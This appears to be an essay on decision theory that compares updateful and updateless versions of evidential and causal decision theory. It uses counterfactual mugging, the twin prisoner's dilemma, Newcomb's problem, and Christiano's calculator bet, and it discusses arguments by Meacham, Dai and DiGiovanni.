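Even with identical requests, the correlation gives EDT a reason to pay only while you are unsure what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Suppose you wrote down this morning how you would respond to heads, and you trust the note completely. Paying on tails then gives you no further evidence about your response to heads, so EDT recommends refusing, just as it recommends taking both boxes once you have seen the million.

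## Evidence or causation, before or after the observation

CDT and EDT both refuse to pay Omega because they update their probabilities on the coin landing tails before calculating expected value. Either theory can be changed to omit this update. MacDermott and colleagues therefore classify decision theories by two distinctions. The first is whether you judge an option by the evidence it provides or by what it causes. The second is whether you choose an act given what you have observed (an updateful theory) or a policy as if you had observed nothing (an updateless theory). Each combination has its own formula for expected value.

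Updateful EDT: E[U | act, observation]

Updateful CDT: E[U | do(act), observation]

Updateless EDT: E[U | policy]

Updateless CDT: E[U | do(policy)]

E[U | ...] is the expected value of the outcome given whatever follows the bar. "Do" means that CDT sets the act or policy and follows only its effects. Without "do", the act or policy is also evidence about its causes.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent observes tails, so refusing is worth $100 more than paying under the two updateful formulas. The updateless formulas do not condition on tails. With a perfect predictor, they give the ex ante values, under which paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing.

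An updateless theory evaluates policies and ignores the observation, and MacDermott and colleagues argue that it has to do both. If you evaluate policies but still condition on tails, you exclude the prize, which you can win only on heads, so the policy of paying is worth −$100. Evaluating acts while ignoring the observation doesn't help either, because you can hand over the $100 only if the coin landed tails, so supposing that you hand it over means supposing tails.

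The classification also has a "functional" option, which counts logical connections as causal ones, so changing what a program does changes what every computer running it does. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, is the updateless version of this option. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say how an agent would discover these logical effects by observation or experiment.

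### Where the four theories disagree

The verdicts in the first two columns below come from MacDermott and colleagues. Those in the last column come from applying their formulas to counterfactual mugging, which their table does not include.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful EDT | Take one box | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateful CDT | Take both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
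| Updateless EDT | Take one box | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | Take one box | Defect | Pay |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you and an exact copy of you must each cooperate or defect without communicating. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, you each get 2 if you both cooperate and 1 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the probability that your twin cooperates.

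EDT, cooperating: 2

EDT, defecting: 1

CDT, cooperating: 2p

CDT, defecting: 2p + 1

If your twin is a perfect copy, EDT treats your choice as conclusive evidence of your twin's. Under CDT, defecting is better by 1 however likely your twin is to cooperate, because your choice has no effect on your twin's. EDT also recommends cooperating with an imperfect copy, as long as the chance that it matches your choice is above 75%. At 90%, for example, the expected value under EDT is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

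In the twin case, you observe nothing before choosing, so ignoring your observations makes no difference. The case therefore separates evidential from causal theories, while counterfactual mugging separates updateful from updateless ones. The table includes every combination of answers to the two problems, so you can't predict whether someone would pay Omega from whether they would cooperate with a twin.

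Newcomb's problem is less useful for telling the two questions apart. You observe nothing in it, yet updateless CDT takes one box and updateful CDT takes two. They differ because updateless CDT evaluates policies, and your policy, unlike your act, influenced the prediction.

### Choosing a policy before the prediction

Updateless CDT recommends paying Omega only if you choose your policy from a standpoint causally prior to the prediction. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor in Newcomb's problem who relies on your DNA at birth. From any standpoint after your birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes, even if you are choosing a policy. If Omega also relied on your DNA, a policy chosen after your birth could not affect the prediction, just as signing Nesov's contract after the prediction could not. Updateless CDT would count only the expected cost of paying and recommend refusing.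 Updateless EDT would still recommend paying, because your policy is good evidence about the prediction no matter when Omega made it.

The twin case also depends on timing. If you could alter yourself before the copying, CDT would recommend becoming someone who cooperates, because your twin would inherit the change. The "defect" entry in the table assumes that the copy already exists.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how expensive this could be in a variant of its blackmail case. The blackmailer has stolen a copy of an AI system's original code and has a virus that would cost the system $150 million unless it paid $100 million to stop it. The blackmailer will release the virus only if the code suggests that the system would pay. After the theft, but before the blackmailer decides, the system can rewrite itself. Resolving to refuse would protect it, because the blackmailer could foresee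 this from the original code. But a system using CDT would conclude that rewriting itself can't affect the prediction, because the blackmailer already has the code. If it is certain that the blackmailer expects it to stay as it is, it would even pay $49 million to avoid becoming a system that refuses.

### A program that never conditions on the coin

*Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Wei Dai posted on LessWrong in 2009, shows how an agent can respond to an observation without updating on it. Dai describes a decision algorithm, S, that takes its memories and sensory data as input. For each possible output, S works out how the programs that might describe its world would run if S gave that output. It then picks the output with the best overall result.

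Counterfactual mugging becomes a short program, with a starting balance of $100:

- If the coin lands tails, run S on the input "tails". If S gives $100, subtract $100 from the balance.
- If the coin lands heads, predict what S would do on the input "tails". If the prediction is that S would give $100, add $10,000.

S values an output by averaging the final balances on heads and tails, with a weight of one half each. With a perfect predictor, the sums are:

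Paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050

Refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = $100

The difference is $4,950, as in the ex ante calculation, even though S's input is "tails". The input determines which of its outputs S is choosing, but S never sets the probability of heads to zero. It still counts the heads run because the prediction there depends on the output it is now choosing.

Usually, an agent like this behaves as if it did update. If nothing in a possible world depends on your present choice, that world adds the same amount to the value of every option, and you can ignore it. Dai illustrates this with an urn holding five red and five white balls. S has to state the probability that each ball drawn will be red, under a scoring rule that rewards accuracy. After one red ball, its best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updated. The difference matters in counterfactual mugging because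 what you do after tails affects what you would have received after heads.

Dai's theory doesn't fit neatly into the table. S estimates the logical consequences of its output using an unspecified "mathematical intuition", so MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with functional theories.

### The case against refusing

Before the toss, followers of CDT and EDT prefer to pay if the coin lands tails. Once it does, they prefer to refuse, although their basic goals haven't changed. This reversal is called dynamic inconsistency. People often have good reason to change a plan when they learn something new, such as leaving an umbrella at home after seeing the forecast. But the plan to pay was made specifically for tails, so anyone who preferred it had already considered the cost.

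Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for paying appeals to reflective consistency, the idea that a decision theory shouldn't recommend its own replacement. If you followed CDT or EDT, expected to meet Omega and could rewrite your own decision-making, you would turn yourself into someone who pays. It seems better to start with a theory you wouldn't need to replace.

Even a good theory can fail this test. Meacham imagines someone who knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before betting on it. They would do better with a rule of always betting on heads than with one of acting on their beliefs at the time. Meacham therefore applies the test only to people who update normally, keep the same desires and expect to go on following their theory. Someone could meet all these conditions before hearing from Omega, so this restriction doesn't exclude counterfactual mugging.

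Before Omega makes its prediction, reflective consistency is a good reason to become someone who pays. It is a weaker reason to pay in Nesov's problem, where you first hear about the deal after the coin has landed. At that point, neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends becoming someone who pays this particular Omega, because the change would cost you $100 and gain you nothing.

### Acting on a commitment you never made

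Meacham uses "Binding Principle" for the view, drawn from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves.

In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve in turn. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she could take the first hundred pieces and stop.

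Meacham accepts that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories can avoid this one, and Meacham gives cohesive decision theory as an example. It recommends whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do, judged by your initial beliefs, even if you never had the chance. The evidential version would recommend paying Omega if your initial beliefs matched the ex ante calculation. The causal version would too, provided your strategy could still affect the prediction.

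An obvious objection to cohesive decision theory is that you should act on what you believe now. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "should" already means what standard decision theory recommends. Meacham holds that a decision theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct answers. This defense protects the theory from a quick refutation, but it gives someone who finds paying Omega absurd no reason to accept it.

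It is also unclear which initial beliefs to use. Meacham finds your actual first beliefs arbitrary and prefers the beliefs you ought to have with no evidence. But without evidence, you can't answer the No-mega objection by pointing out that Omega is the one standing in front of you. Oddly, the theory can also recommend that an alcoholic go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink once she is there.

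Anthony DiGiovanni defends refusing in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. On this view, you should commit to paying if you get the chance, but refuse if you were "born into" the problem without a commitment. These recommendations are consistent because EDT compares only the acts available to you, and refusing is available unless you have made a fully binding commitment. On this view, the heads world also gives you no reason to pay, because it doesn't exist. DiGiovanni accepts that this won't persuade someone whose basic principle is that decisions should be best from an earlier standpoint.

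One commenter imagined a person who becomes convinced of updatelessness late in life and thinks that their fifteen-year-old self would have resolved to follow it, had they known about it. The commenter asked why this person shouldn't act as if the teenager had made that resolution. DiGiovanni replied that failing to make it was a mistake only from the viewpoint of a hypothetical predecessor, which isn't yours. DiGiovanni's answer seems better for Nesov's problem because, although keeping a promise to your past self may be admirable, your past self never asked for one in that problem.

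*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes resolving now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, out of loyalty to your past self, even when doing so looks irrational. The post treats this as separate from the choice between EDT and CDT, and adapts a case by Will MacAskill to show what the resolution could require. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box will cover your living room in glitter. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there only because it expected you to go right. Before the prediction, you might well have committed to going left, since that policy would almost certainly save you hours of cleaning at a minuscule risk of death. Now you can see the bomb, and the resolution requires you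 to go left anyway. Someone who pays Omega because the policy was best in advance needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply here.

Intuitions about such cases conflict, and DiGiovanni's *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) argues that they shouldn't settle the matter. A feeling that you should choose some act is at most a sign that there are reasons for it, and you have to assess those reasons separately. If you feel sure that you should cooperate with your twin, you still have to ask whether evidence of good outcomes is a reason to act, or whether you can in some sense control your twin's choice. This argument challenges Meacham's way of justifying a theory. It also means that refusing isn't justified just because giving $100 to a stranger seems absurd.

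### Christiano's calculator

If the two questions are independent, a follower of EDT can choose whether to update. Paul Christiano argues that they shouldn't update at all, using a bet that *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses.

You think a mathematical statement has a 50% chance of being true. A calculator that is 99% reliable then outputs "true". You are offered a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. The bet is worthwhile only if you are more than 99.9% sure. At 99% confidence, its expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, so you should turn it down.

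Suppose the universe is so large that N copies of you face this decision, each with their own calculator. Copies who see the same answer make the same choice, and you care equally about everyone's winnings. You treat uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and win $1 each. If it is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and lose $1,000 each, or $10N in total.

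EDT, betting after updating: 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N = $0.88N

EDT, betting without updating: 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N = −$4.505N

A follower of EDT who updates on the calculator's answer takes the bet. They use the answer twice, first to raise the probability of the statement and then to count how many copies are betting with them. As a result, they would accept odds of up to about 99.99%. Without the update, they would accept odds of up to 99%, which the calculator's reliability seems to justify.

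The result depends on the assumptions about copies and impartial values. If you care only about your own winnings, the bet's expected value after updating is −$9.01, so you refuse it. Christiano therefore treats whether to be updateless in cases like the transparent boxes as partly a question of whom you care about, and leaves open what a selfish person should do.

DiGiovanni replies that using the answer twice may be legitimate. If your evidence makes one world more likely, and more people in that world choose as you do, both facts seem relevant to what you should do. You could still commit in advance to refusing the bet, just as you could commit to paying Omega. DiGiovanni also objects to choosing a way of forming beliefs because of the bets it leads to, since the probability of a mathematical statement shouldn't depend on whether you follow EDT or care about your copies. If considerations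 such as simplicity can help you choose your starting beliefs, as Christiano allows, it is hard to see why they can't also help you choose how to update.

An agent who follows EDT can also avoid the bet without agreeing to pay Omega. One updating rule, which DiGiovanni discusses, eliminates only the worlds in which nobody observes what you have observed. In the calculator case, some copies see "true" whether or not the statement is true, so the rule leaves the statement's probability at 50% and the agent refuses the bet. In counterfactual mugging, if Omega uses no simulations, nobody hears "tails" in a world where the coin landed heads, so the rule eliminates heads and the agent refuses to pay.

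This rule has problems of its own. You have to say that the statement is still only 50% likely after a reliable calculator has evaluated it as true, even though you would bet on it at 99%. DiGiovanni also cites a case by Vincent Conitzer in which followers of EDT who use the rule accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. The people in this case make the same decision after slightly different observations, so the rule doesn't stop them from counting their evidence twice. If you think a decision theory must never allow such losses, you have a reason to give up updating entirely, and then EDT would recommend paying Omega.
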